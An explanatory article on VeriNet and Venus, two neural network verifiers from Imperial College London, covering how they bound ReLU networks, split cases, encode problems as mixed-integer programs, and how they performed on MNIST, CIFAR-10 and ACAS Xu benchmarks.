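# VeriNet and Venus: Imperial College London's neural network verifiers and their results

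## What do VeriNet and Venus prove about a neural network?

VeriNet and Venus are programs that try to prove that a neural network behaves as specified on every input in a given set, including inputs nobody has tested. Alessio Lomuscio's research group at Imperial College London published both in 2020. Interest in such programs, called neural network verifiers, comes largely from safety-critical uses such as aircraft and autonomous vehicles, which typically require certification. It also comes from the discovery that tiny changes to an image can change how a network classifies it.

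### The verification problem

A verifier analyses a neural network after training, when the weights are constants and the network is a fixed function. The network takes in numbers such as pixel values or sensor readings, passes them through layers of nodes, and outputs other numbers. Each node in a hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies an activation function to the result. The most common activation function in this literature is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise.

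A verification problem consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs and a condition on the outputs. A verifier checks whether every allowed input produces an output that meets the condition. An allowed input whose output breaks the condition is called a counterexample, and one is enough to prove that the network fails the check.

The condition has to be mathematical, which rules out much of what people would like to verify. Bollig (2026) observes in *Verification of Neural Networks* that it is extremely hard to write down when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who could do so would probably not need a network. Properties such as fairness and robustness are easier to define. A fairness condition might require that a loan decision stay the same when only the applicant's gender changes. Most experiments with VeriNet and Venus concern robustness.

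Local robustness means that a classifier gives the same label to every input within a given distance of one example. Take an image that the network assigns to class c, and choose a perturbation radius ε, the most by which any single pixel may change. The allowed inputs are then all the images x' within that radius. The network outputs one score per class, and the highest score wins. Writing f(x')_t for the score of class t, Henriksen and Lomuscio, in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, the 2020 paper on VeriNet, call the network safe if

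f(x')_c > f(x')_t for every allowed x' and every other class t.

A tie counts as a failure. With ten classes the problem breaks up into nine smaller ones, each comparing c with one rival.

This property covers only one image and one radius, so experimenters usually repeat the check on 50 or 100 images and count the successes. It also doesn't establish that c is the right label. A network that misreads a handwritten 4 as a 9 may give the same wrong label to every image within the radius.

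### Proof and testing

The usual way to check a network is to run it on a test set and count the errors. Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, describe this as "obviously incomplete", because there are too many possible inputs to test. A small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 input values. If each may move up or down by ε, the allowed inputs fill a 784-dimensional box with 2^784 corners, or about 10^236. A targeted search for counterexamples does much better than random sampling, and any counterexample it finds is conclusive, but if it finds none, counterexamples may still exist.

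A verifier is sound if it never reports a network safe when a counterexample exists, and complete if it settles every verification problem given enough time. Many verifiers are sound but incomplete. They replace the network with a simpler overestimate of its possible outputs, and if the overestimate meets the condition, the network must meet it too. If the overestimate breaks the condition, the cause may be a real counterexample or the imprecision of the estimate, and an incomplete verifier cannot determine which. However, incomplete verifiers are faster on larger networks.

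Venus accepts only ReLU networks, and Imperial College London's entry for it in a catalogue of research tools lists it as sound and complete. VeriNet also accepts networks with the smooth, S-shaped sigmoid and tanh activation functions. Henriksen and Lomuscio prove that VeriNet is complete for ReLU networks and sound for the others.

Both guarantees have limits. "Enough time" can be very long, and the two teams gave each problem at most an hour in their experiments, so some problems ended undecided. The theorems also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Lomuscio and Maganti warned that rounding could make a forbidden output look unreachable when it is not, and they built a small tolerance (usually a total of 10^-6) into their constraints. Henriksen and Lomuscio state that neither VeriNet nor its competitors Neurify and Marabou are sound with respect to floating-point arithmetic,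 though they know of no published case in which this affected a robustness result. Even so, a "safe" verdict from such a tool is somewhat weaker than a mathematical proof.

### Where the two tools came from

The Imperial group's work on verifying ReLU networks began with controllers rather than images. In 2017 Lomuscio and Maganti showed how to rewrite a question about a ReLU network as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). A linear program optimises a linear function under linear constraints; a mixed-integer one also has variables that must be whole numbers, here 0 or 1. Each ReLU node has one such variable, which records whether the node passes on its input or outputs zero. An off-the-shelf solver, Gurobi, then searches for a solution.

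Lomuscio and Maganti's main example was a network that balances a pole on a moving cart by pushing the cart left or right. It had three hidden layers of 16 nodes each. They asked about reachability, meaning whether any allowed input can make the network produce a given output. An unwanted output is unreachable exactly when every allowed input avoids it, so answering this question also solves the verification problem. For three of their four questions, the solver showed that no bad input existed. The fourth question was whether the network always prefers a push to the right by a clear margin, as it should, when the cart is near the left end of its track and the pole is close to upright. In under a second, the solver found a state in which it did not. They also tried larger networks, including a text classifier with 512 hidden nodes, which took about 40 seconds.

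This approach led to a tool called NSVerify. *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis* (Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues, AAAI 2020) then introduced Venus, which keeps the MILP formulation but reduces the search that the solver has to do. The paper uses NSVerify as its baseline.

VeriNet began separately, as an MSc project under Lomuscio's supervision. Henriksen (2019) wrote it up as a thesis, *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, and a conference paper of the same title followed at ECAI 2020. VeriNet bounds the network's outputs with linear equations (symbolic interval propagation) and leaves the hidden nodes out of the program it passes to the solver. DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded part of the work on both VeriNet and Venus through its Assured Autonomy programme. British public funders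 and academies, including the Royal Academy of Engineering, also contributed.

Three sets of test problems recur in the experiments:

- MNIST is a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels each.
- CIFAR-10 is a collection of colour images of objects in ten classes, such as airplanes, cars and cats. Each has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 inputs.
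- ACAS Xu is a family of 45 networks from an early prototype of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU nodes, takes in the speed and course of the aircraft and of a nearby intruder, and outputs advice that either the way is clear or the aircraft should turn (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017, *Reluplex*). A typical property to verify is that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away. These networks have only a few inputs, while the image classifiers have hundreds or thousands, and a method that works well on one kind can do badly on the other.

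### Why ReLU nodes make the problem hard

A network without activation functions would be a linear function, and a linear program could find its worst case efficiently. ReLU nodes make the network nonlinear, but each node has only two linear pieces. If its input is positive, the node is active and passes the value on; otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. Once the state of every node is fixed, the network is linear over the inputs that produce those states. A verifier could in principle solve a linear problem for every combination of states.

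Many nodes don't need this treatment. If the verifier has computed lower and upper bounds on a node's input over the whole allowed set, the node is always active when the lower bound is at least zero and always inactive when the upper bound is at most zero. Such a node is called stable. A node whose bounds lie on both sides of zero is unstable, and the verifier has to consider both of its states. With N unstable nodes there are up to 2^N combinations. If all 300 nodes of an ACAS Xu network were unstable, there would be up to about 2 × 10^90.

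The number of cases is finite, so after enough splitting, no overestimate remains. Henriksen and Lomuscio's completeness proof relies on this. Bollig reaches a more general result by translating ReLU networks into a logic of linear inequalities that has a decision procedure. In practice, nobody checks every case. Katz and colleagues found that their verifier could ignore many of the ReLU nodes during a search.

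Katz and colleagues proved that verification is NP-complete, even for simple properties. The search for a counterexample is in NP because a proposed counterexample can be checked quickly by running the network on it. It is also NP-complete, so a method that was fast even in the worst case would give a fast method for every other problem in NP. Showing that a network is safe is the complementary task, and *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that it is correspondingly hard (coNP-hard), even for a network with one hidden layer and a single output.

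In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) shows why exact verification is hard by converting a logical formula into a neural network. The formula has m clauses, each of which requires at least one of three true-or-false statements to hold. The network has one hidden layer with four ReLU nodes per clause, and its inputs range from 0 to 1. Its largest output is exactly (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment of true and false leaves unsatisfied. A fast method for deciding whether the output ever reaches m/3 would therefore also quickly decide whether the formula has a solution, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

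Soltanalian shows that, under a standard assumption about randomised algorithms, no sound and complete verifier runs in polynomial expected time on every such network, even after small random noise has altered all the weights. The difficulty therefore does not depend on perfectly aligned weights. The theorem is about adversarially chosen networks, so it does not imply that networks trained on real data are usually hard to verify. The experience of people who build verifiers suggests that difficulty varies a great deal.

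NP-completeness does not imply that verifying a neural network must take exponential time, and the usual argument that it must no longer holds. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, showed that enumerating a network's linear regions is "essentially optimal" if the exponential time hypothesis is true. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, describes this as the hypothesis that the worst-case time for solving a Boolean satisfiability problem is exponential. An OpenAI model refuted it in October 2026, so the optimality claim has lost its support, but the NP-hardness results stand. The refutation is unlikely to make verifiers much faster soon. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the new algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071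 variables and clauses, which covers anything that fits in a computer's memory.

### A small network, and the trouble with simple bounds

Since only unstable nodes force a verifier to split cases, a great deal depends on how tight the bounds are. A very small network is enough to show what can go wrong. It comes from the Venus paper, with one node left out. There are two inputs, x1 between 0 and 1 and x2 between −1 and 1. The first layer has two ReLU nodes, whose inputs are

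a = x1 + x2 and b = −x1 + x2.

The second layer computes

c = ReLU(a) − ReLU(b).

Suppose the specification is that c never falls below zero.

The simplest way to get bounds is interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper limit for each quantity forward through the network. Each weight multiplies the limits, and a negative weight also swaps them. For a, the smallest value is 0 + (−1) = −1 and the largest is 1 + 1 = 2. For b, the term −x1 lies between −1 and 0, so b lies between −2 and 1. Both nodes are unstable. ReLU replaces negative values with 0, so ReLU(a) lies between 0 and 2 and ReLU(b) between 0 and 1. The lower limit for c is then 0 − 1 = −1, and the upper limit is 2 − 0 = 2.

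| Quantity | Interval arithmetic | True range |
|---|---|---|
| a | [−1, 2] | [−1, 2] |
| b | [−2, 1] | [−2, 1] |
| ReLU(a) | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| ReLU(b) | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| c | [−1, 2] | [0, 2] |

Every row except the last is exact. To reach −1, c would need ReLU(b) = 1 and ReLU(a) = 0 at the same input. This can't happen, because a − b = 2·x1, which is never negative, so ReLU(a) is always at least as large as ReLU(b). The lowest value of c is therefore 0, which it reaches at x1 = 0 and x2 = 1. The upper limit of 2 is correct, since x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 give a = 2 and b = 0.

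The specification therefore holds, but interval arithmetic cannot confirm it, because the method treats a and b as independent even though both depend on the same two inputs. Henriksen identifies this as the method's main drawback, because the nodes of a network usually cannot all reach their extremes together. Botoeva and colleagues note that the error also accumulates, since each layer starts from the loose bounds of the one before.

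Loose bounds can also create extra cases. In the Venus paper, c is the input to another ReLU node. The true range of c is [0, 2], so that node is always active and would need no splitting. But the computed range is [−1, 2], so the node counts as unstable, and the number of combinations doubles from four to eight. VeriNet and Venus both try to close this gap between computed and true ranges. VeriNet mainly uses better equations for the bounds, while Venus mainly works out which combinations of node states cannot occur.

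## How does VeriNet work, and what did its authors' experiments show?

VeriNet keeps track of the inputs that nodes share by describing each node with a linear equation in the network's inputs, a technique called symbolic interval propagation (SIP). The equations give bounds on the outputs, and VeriNet tightens these bounds in a loop:

1. It carries the equations forward through the layers, which gives bounds on the score of every class.
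2. For each wrong class, a linear programming (LP) solver looks for an allowed input at which the bounds leave room for that class to win. If no wrong class has such an input, the network is safe.
3. If the solver returns an input, VeriNet runs the network on it. If the input isn't a real counterexample, a short gradient search starts from it and looks for one nearby.
4. If the search finds nothing, VeriNet picks one node, splits the problem into two cases and goes back to step 1 for each.

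The loop ends when every branch is safe, when a counterexample turns up, or when time runs out.

### One equation per node

A ReLU function bends at zero, so a linear equation can't pass through an unstable node unchanged. VeriNet encloses the function between two straight lines, a linear relaxation. For a node whose input z lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, the lines are

lower line: u/(u − l) · z
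upper line: u/(u − l) · (z − l)

Both lines have slope u/(u − l), so the gap between them is −l·u/(u − l) everywhere. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) introduced this pair of lines in Neurify, the verifier that VeriNet builds on and competes with.

Standard SIP keeps two equations for each node, one for its lower bound and one for its upper bound. This is a weakness when an early node affects a later one along several paths, because the calculation may use the early node's upper bound along one path and its lower bound along another, even though the node has only one output at a time.

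VeriNet uses error-based symbolic interval propagation (SIP), a variant from a later version of Neurify that keeps one equation and a list of errors for each node. The equation gives the node's input, assuming every earlier node is on its lower line. Each error belongs to one earlier unstable node and gives how far the value could move if that node were on its upper line instead. At a ReLU node, VeriNet multiplies the equation and its errors by the slope of the lines, then adds the gap between the lines as a new error. It applies the next layer's weights to both the equations and the errors, so errors that reach a node along different paths can partly cancel.

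The lower bound of a node is the smallest value of its equation over the allowed inputs, plus all its negative errors. The upper bound is the largest value plus all the positive errors. To compare two classes, VeriNet first subtracts one class's equation and error list from the other's, so that more terms can cancel.

Wang and colleagues measured how much the equations help on 100 MNIST images. Their relaxation cut the average width of the output range to about half of what interval arithmetic gave (from 112 to 52 on a network with 48 ReLU nodes). The advantage can disappear on tiny networks. In the MSc thesis behind VeriNet, Henriksen gives an example with one input and three ReLU nodes. Interval arithmetic finds the exact output range, 0 to 1, while error-based SIP gives −1/6 to 1 because its lower line drops below zero, which a ReLU output never does.

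### Searching and splitting

The LP solver works with the bounds, not the network itself, so the input it returns may not be a real counterexample. The gradient search starts from that input and steps in the direction that most reduces the lead of the correct class over the wrong one. After each step, VeriNet moves the point back inside the allowed set if necessary and tests it on the network. In the thesis version, the search took five steps, ran only at every fifth level of branching, and used a few percent of the running time.

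If a split is necessary, the choice of node matters a great deal, since each split can double the work. VeriNet ranks the nodes with an impact score, which it reads off the errors at the output layer. Write E(k, h) for the error that hidden node h contributes to the score of class k, and T for the set of wrong classes that the bounds have not yet ruled out. The score of h is

|T| · (size of E(c, h) if it is negative, else 0) + the sum, over t in T, of E(t, h) where it is positive.

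Negative errors reduce the lower bound of the correct class c, and positive errors raise the upper bounds of the competing classes. The first term is weighted by |T| because a tighter lower bound for c helps in the comparison with every competing class.

For a ReLU node, one branch assumes that the input is at most zero and the other that it is at least zero. VeriNet gives these assumptions to the LP solver as constraints and also uses them to tighten the relaxations. It recomputes only the layers after the split node and doesn't revisit a wrong class it has already ruled out.

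### A proof on the small network

The small network has inputs x1 between 0 and 1 and x2 between −1 and 1, with a = x1 + x2, b = −x1 + x2 and c = ReLU(a) − ReLU(b). Suppose the specification is c > −3/4, which is weaker than the earlier one.

Node a lies between −1 and 2, so its lines have slope 2/3 and a gap of 2/3. Node b lies between −2 and 1, so its slope is 1/3, and its gap is also 2/3. With both nodes on their lower lines, the equation for c is

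(2/3)(x1 + x2) − (1/3)(−x1 + x2) = x1 + x2/3.

The errors are +2/3 from a and −2/3 from b, because b has a negative coefficient in c. The smallest value of the equation is −1/3, at x1 = 0 and x2 = −1. Adding b's error gives a lower bound of −1, the same bound interval arithmetic gives, so the first attempt fails.

The LP solver can now return any point where x1 + x2/3 − 2/3 is at most −3/4. Both a and b are negative at all such points, so the actual value of c is 0 and the gradient is zero. The search finds no counterexample, and none exists.

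VeriNet therefore has to split a node. Only b's error lowers the bound, so b has an impact score of 2/3 and a has a score of zero. The two branches are:

- **b inactive.** ReLU(b) is 0, and the equation for c becomes (2/3)(x1 + x2). Its smallest value is −2/3.
- **b active.** ReLU(b) equals b, and the equation becomes (5/3)x1 − x2/3. Its smallest value is −1/3.

The only remaining error is a's +2/3, which does not affect the lower bound. Both bounds are above −3/4, so the specification holds. Proving the stronger claim that c never falls below zero would also require splitting a, which would cover all four combinations of node states.

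### Sigmoid and tanh

VeriNet is complete only for ReLU networks, where each half of a split function is a straight line, so splitting a node removes its relaxation error. Sigmoid and tanh functions are curved on both sides of any split, so each half still needs a relaxation. Splitting reduces the error but may not eliminate it, and VeriNet may never settle a problem with a very small margin.

Good relaxations matter all the more here, and Henriksen and Lomuscio derive the lines that leave the smallest area between line and curve. For the upper line there are three cases:

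- If the straight line between the curve's two endpoints stays above the curve, it is the best choice.
- Otherwise, the best choice is the tangent at the midpoint of the input interval, if that tangent stays above the curve.
- If neither line works, the best choice is the tangent that passes through the curve's lower endpoint. No formula gives this tangent, so VeriNet approaches it step by step. Every intermediate tangent is already a valid bound, and stopping early costs only precision.

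The lower line follows in the same way. In Henriksen's thesis experiments, with ε = 0.03 and pixel values from 0 to 1, an older relaxation proved 23 of 97 images safe without splitting. The new one proved 95 in almost the same time (under 0.2 seconds per image).

VeriNet also proved more images safe than DeepPoly, an incomplete method, on sigmoid and tanh networks with 3,000 hidden nodes. Part of that difference may arise because DeepPoly accounts for rounding errors and VeriNet does not.

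### The 2020 experiments

Henriksen and Lomuscio compared VeriNet mainly with Neurify, which they considered the most scalable complete verifier for high-dimensional inputs. They tested both tools on three fully connected MNIST networks from the Neurify paper, with 48, 100 and 1,024 ReLU nodes, using perturbation radii from 1 to 15 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. Of 1,344 problems, 810 were safe and 453 unsafe, and both tools timed out on the other 81.

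VeriNet was about ten times faster than Neurify on most of the safe problems that required branching. In the thesis experiments, however, Neurify was faster on four of the hardest problems, and VeriNet timed out on three of them. Neurify splits nodes layer by layer, starting from the first, and Henriksen's best guess was that this order helps when a proof has to split almost every unstable node. Early splits also tighten the bounds of later nodes, which the impact score does not account for.

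VeriNet was 4,068 times faster than Neurify in total on the unsafe problems, counting each of Neurify's timeouts as 3,600 seconds. In a slightly different run reported in the thesis, VeriNet found 454 counterexamples in about 10 seconds, while Neurify found 444 in about 6,000 seconds and timed out on nine more problems. Without the timeouts, the ratio is still above 600. Almost all of the gain comes from the gradient search, since VeriNet had to branch on only one unsafe problem. The result is good evidence that a verifier should include such a search, but weak evidence about the quality of VeriNet's bounds or its choice of splits. Henriksen did not compare the search with dedicated attack programs, which only look for counterexamples.

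Adaptive splitting helped more clearly on a convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 ReLU nodes. At ε = 5, VeriNet proved 42 of 50 images safe and Neurify 37. Neurify did not split nodes in the convolutional layers, so it ran out of nodes to split and left some problems unresolved.

The comparison partly reflects differences in implementation rather than method. Henriksen attributes the gains on easy problems mainly to lower start-up overhead. Brix and Noll (2020), in *Debona*, rewrote parts of Neurify and found performance bottlenecks and bugs. In two of their 7,000 analyses, Neurify reported that no counterexample existed when one did. Henriksen and Lomuscio had also found a bug that could affect Neurify's results on convolutional networks, and they fixed it as well as they could before running the comparison.

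Their largest test was a CIFAR-10 network with 56,384 ReLU nodes and an accuracy of about 86%. To their knowledge, no complete method had verified a larger network. They tried 50 images at each radius:

| ε | Proved safe | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 49 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 43 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 37 | 9 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 13 | 37 |
| 1 | 0 | 23 | 27 |

The paper does not state the pixel scale for this network, but it is very probably 0 to 255, as for MNIST. If pixels ran from 0 to 1, a radius of 1 would allow every possible image and counterexamples would be easy to find, but 27 cases stayed undecided.

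Ordinary image files store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, so they can't record a change smaller than 1. The proofs are valid, but they cover only changes this small. At a radius of 0.5, VeriNet could not prove any image safe. The number of nodes is therefore a poor measure of how far a verifier scales unless the radius is also given.

Memory was a second limit. This network's first layer has about 35,000 nodes, and each node's equation has a coefficient for each of about 3,000 inputs. Storing that layer's equations can take several hundred megabytes, and each parallel process needs its own copy, so Henriksen had to reduce the number of processes to six to avoid running out of memory.

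### DEEPSPLIT

In 2021, Henriksen and Lomuscio's *DEEPSPLIT* accounted for the benefit that the impact score had missed. (Chen and co-authors' DeepSplit is an unrelated method.) The paper describes a verifier for ReLU networks whose techniques later became part of VeriNet. The verifier keeps VeriNet's loop and changes three parts of it.

The first change is to how DEEPSPLIT chooses which node to split. Splitting a node removes its own error from the output bounds, and the 2020 score measured this direct effect. Splitting also narrows the bounds of later nodes, which tightens their relaxations. DEEPSPLIT estimates this indirect effect as a fraction. Suppose a later node has an upper bound of 4, and an early node contributes an error of +1 to it. Splitting the early node should lower the bound by about 1, a quarter of the way to zero, where the later node would become stable. DEEPSPLIT therefore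 adds a quarter of the later node's score to the early node's score. It starts at the last hidden layer and works backwards, so the scores accumulate through the network. Venus also analyses how nodes affect each other, but its dependencies are all-or-nothing.

The second change is to the bounds. Error-based SIP forces the two lines of a relaxation to be parallel, which Brix and Noll had identified as a source of loose bounds in Neurify. DEEPSPLIT adds reversed SIP, which starts at a node and substitutes backwards, layer by layer, to the inputs. Its lower line can have a different slope from the upper one. The lower line is zero if u is smaller than |l|, and has slope 1 otherwise. Reversed SIP is often tighter, but not always. On the small network, it gives c a lower bound of −4/3, which is looser than the −1 from error-based SIP. DEEPSPLIT therefore runs both and keeps the tighter bound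 for each node.

The third change is to the LP solver's constraints. In 2020 VeriNet used the worst-case errors separately in each split constraint, so the solver could in effect place the same node on different lines in different constraints. DEEPSPLIT gives each such node a variable between 0 and 1 that records how far the node sits between its lower and upper lines. All the constraints share this variable, which rules out some impossible combinations.

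Henriksen and Lomuscio tested DEEPSPLIT on seven MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks from the first VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition. All tools ran on the same 12-core machine with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. On the fully connected networks, DEEPSPLIT was 90 times faster than VeriNet and 157 times faster than nnenum, a verifier from Stony Brook University. On the convolutional networks, it was 12.3 times faster than VeriNet and 7.4 times faster than nnenum. Each ratio compares the two tools on their n fastest cases, where n is the number of cases the less successful tool solved, so the two sets of cases may differ.

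The gains in problems solved were smaller. On the fully connected networks, DEEPSPLIT proved 109 cases safe and nnenum 107. DEEPSPLIT also found 68 counterexamples, compared with VeriNet's 66, and had 21% fewer timeouts than nnenum. The gap was wider on the convolutional networks, where DEEPSPLIT proved 240 cases safe, compared with VeriNet's 188, and had 35% fewer timeouts than nnenum. The complete version of ERAN, another toolkit, proved 251 safe, but it was much slower and found only three counterexamples, while DEEPSPLIT and VeriNet each found 42.

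To measure each change separately, Henriksen and Lomuscio removed one at a time and ran DEEPSPLIT on a two-layer MNIST network:

| Version | Cases solved | Time (seconds) | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DEEPSPLIT | 75 | 31.6 | – |
| Direct effect only | 75 | 429.9 | 13.6 times |
| No reversed SIP | 72 | 5,568.3 | 176 times |
| Old LP encoding | 75 | 184.7 | 5.9 times |

The largest gain came from the extra set of bounds, not from the splitting method in the paper's title. This result comes from one shallow network, though, and indirect effects can't build up much over two layers. A group at RWTH Aachen independently made a similar addition. Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022) report in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* that the competition version of Debona builds on the 2020 VeriNet and uses reversed SIP when error-based SIP fails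 to prove a property.

### Larger image models

The group's later work with VeriNet moved from independent pixel changes to bias fields, which are changes in brightness that vary across an image, such as the uneven shading in some MRI scans. *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers* (2021), a paper from Imperial and the Technical University of Munich, shows how to express a bias field as extra network operations, so that an ordinary verifier can handle the combined network. The resulting tool, VeriNetBF, adds GPU support and can split the input ranges. It could analyse models with up to 6.5 million ReLU nodes, on data that included ImageNet photographs and MRI scans.

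That is more than 100 times the size of the 2020 CIFAR-10 network, but the two problems are very different. Only a few numbers are needed to describe a bias field. In a CIFAR-10 benchmark that the VeriNet team contributed to the 2022 competition, the combined network has 16 inputs, compared with 3,072 when every pixel can vary separately. Having fewer inputs shortens the equations and makes it practical to split the input ranges.

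The same bounds can also help train networks that are easier to verify. In *Robust Training of Neural Networks against Bias Field Perturbations*, Henriksen and Lomuscio (2023) found that interval arithmetic often gives very loose bounds for bias fields, which can harm training. Networks they trained with SIP bounds instead had up to 31% higher certified robustness and were also more accurate.

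## How does Venus work, and what did its authors' experiments show?

Like NSVerify, Venus writes the whole network into a MILP and leaves most of the branching to the solver, Gurobi. Most of what Botoeva and colleagues added helps shorten Gurobi's search. VeriNet, by contrast, leaves the hidden nodes out of its solver's program and chooses every split itself.

### From network to program

Stable nodes are linear and need no binary variable. An unstable node needs a variable δ that is either 0 or 1. If the node's input z lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, its output y must satisfy

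y ≥ 0
y ≥ z
y ≤ u · δ
y ≤ z − l · (1 − δ)

When δ = 0, the first and third inequalities force y = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0, so the node is inactive. When δ = 1, the second and fourth force y = z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0, so the node is active.

This is the "big-M" encoding, named after a large constant M that can replace the bounds. Liu, Arnon and colleagues (2019) point out in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that NSVerify is sound and complete only if M is large enough. But an M larger than necessary loosens the solver's estimates. Venus uses each node's own bounds, which it computes with SIP.

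The program also contains the limits on the inputs and the negation of the specification. If the specification is that c never falls below zero, the program requires c to be below zero. Any solution gives a counterexample, which is an allowed input that violates the specification, along with the value of every node for that input. If the program is infeasible, meaning it has no solution, the network meets the specification.

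Gurobi first lets every δ take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the MILP into an ordinary linear program. If this relaxed program has no solution, the network is safe. Otherwise Gurobi picks a δ with a fractional value, sets it to 0 in one branch and 1 in the other, and solves the relaxed program again for each.

The relaxed constraints confine each node to a triangle. Its top edge is the upper line from VeriNet's relaxation, but its bottom edges follow the ReLU function itself, whereas VeriNet's error-based SIP uses a second sloping line there. For the small network (x1 in [0, 1], x2 in [−1, 1], a = x1 + x2, b = −x1 + x2, c = ReLU(a) − ReLU(b)), the relaxed program gives c a lower bound of −2/3 without any branching, while error-based SIP gives −1. The −2/3 bound is enough to prove c > −3/4, for which VeriNet needed a split.

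One split on b then proves that c never falls below zero. If b is inactive, c equals ReLU(a), which is never negative. If b is active, c is at least a − b, which is 2·x1. VeriNet would have to split both nodes. But the program grows with the network, and Gurobi has to solve a version of it at every branch.

### Dependencies and cuts

In the Venus paper's example, c feeds a third ReLU node, which is unstable under interval arithmetic. Gurobi does not connect that node's state with the state of b until it has tried the combinations. Venus looks in advance for such dependencies, in which fixing one ReLU node as active or inactive forces the state of another.

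For nodes in consecutive layers the test is simple. Suppose node q feeds node r with weight w, the output of q is at most u_q, and the input of r lies between l_r and u_r. If q is inactive, its contribution to r disappears, and so

r must be inactive if u_r − w·u_q ≤ 0
r must be active if l_r − w·u_q ≥ 0.

Fixing q as active forces nothing under this test, because its output can still be anything from 0 to u_q.

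In the small network, b feeds c with weight −1, the output of b is at most 1, and the lower bound of c is −1. The second test gives −1 + 1 = 0, so if b is inactive, c lies between 0 and 2 and its node must be active. (The caption of the paper's illustration has c becoming inactive, but the derivation in the text shows the opposite.) Venus can express this as a linear constraint, or cut:

δ_b + δ_c ≥ 1.

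The cut removes one of the four combinations, the case in which both nodes are inactive. In a network with N unstable nodes, a single dependency removes a quarter of the 2^N combinations, though different dependencies may remove some of the same ones.

Nodes in the same layer need a different test, because neither feeds the other. Venus computes the range of each node's input assuming the other node's input is zero. In the small network, a equals 2·x1 when b is zero, and b equals −2·x1 when a is zero. If the first range were entirely positive and the second entirely negative, an active b would force a to be active. Both ranges include zero here, so the test narrowly misses this dependency, but it would find it if the range of x1 started at 0.1.

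Few dependencies exist at the start of a search, since one node on its own rarely changes the state of another. Venus therefore runs the analysis during Gurobi's search, using callbacks, which let outside code run while the solver is working. Venus reads which nodes Gurobi has fixed so far, recomputes the bounds, tests pairs of nodes, and adds a cut for each dependency it finds. A dependency may hold only because of how Gurobi fixed those earlier nodes, so the cut has to include them. If Gurobi had already fixed a further node d as inactive, the cut would be δ_b + δ_c + δ_d ≥ 1, which has no effect in branches where d is active.

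The analysis takes time, and each cut makes the solver's programs larger. Botoeva and colleagues found that Venus was fastest on MNIST when it ran the analysis at roughly one in every 4,000 to 7,000 callbacks.

In *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025) later derived cuts of the same form in a different way. Once their verifier has proved a branch safe, such as the branch in which two given nodes are both inactive, it adds a cut that excludes that combination everywhere else in the search. Venus's cuts exclude only combinations that can't occur in the network, whereas these cuts exclude combinations that may occur but can't be part of a counterexample.

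### Ideal cuts

Venus also uses a set of single-node cuts from *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018). The big-M encoding uses only a node's total input z and ignores the separate values that make it up. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a node with input z = x1 + x2 − 1.5, where x1 and x2 each lie between 0 and 1. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, z is −0.5 and the true output is 0, but with δ = 0.5 the relaxed big-M constraints allow an output of 0.25.

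The constraint y ≤ x2 − 0.5·δ excludes this false solution without excluding any real one. There is one such constraint for every subset of the node's incoming connections, so a node with 500 connections has 2^500 of them. No solver could hold them all, but a quick calculation finds the one that the current relaxed solution violates most, and only that one needs to be added to the program. The full set of constraints gives the tightest possible relaxation of a single node, so Anderson and colleagues call the encoding ideal. On a small MNIST network, the encoding reduced Gurobi's average time from 1,233 to 174 seconds.

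### Splitting the input range

Before it builds any program, Venus may divide the set of allowed inputs into smaller boxes. It tries halving each input's range and computes the stability ratio, the share of nodes that are stable, in each half. It then splits the range of the input that gives the highest average ratio. In the small network, halving x1 leaves all three nodes unstable in both halves. Halving x2 makes node a stable in the upper half and nodes b and c stable in the lower half, so Venus would choose x2.

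Venus repeats this for each new box, as long as the ratio improves enough to justify the extra depth. The method suits networks with few inputs. Cutting each of an ACAS Xu network's five input ranges once gives 32 boxes, while doing the same for all 784 pixels of an MNIST image would give 2^784.

### The 2020 experiments

Botoeva and colleagues compared Venus with NSVerify, Neurify and Marabou on a four-core desktop computer with 16 GB of memory. Each query had a limit of one hour, and each benchmark had an overall limit of 24 hours. The MNIST network had two hidden layers of 512 nodes, and the CIFAR-10 network had three, with 2,048 nodes in total. They checked local robustness for 100 images on each, with perturbation radii of 0.05 and 0.01. The ACAS Xu queries were safety properties from earlier work. The table gives the number of queries solved and the total time in seconds:

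| Tool | MNIST (100 queries) | CIFAR-10 (100 queries) | ACAS Xu (172 queries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venus | 100 (5,953) | 100 (857) | 170 (19,643) |
| NSVerify | 95 (26,907) | 100 (6,899) | 6 (86,400) |
| Neurify | 65 (126,007) | 76 (87,178) | 167 (23,629) |
| Marabou | 0 (86,400) | 0 (86,400) | 156 (140,917) |

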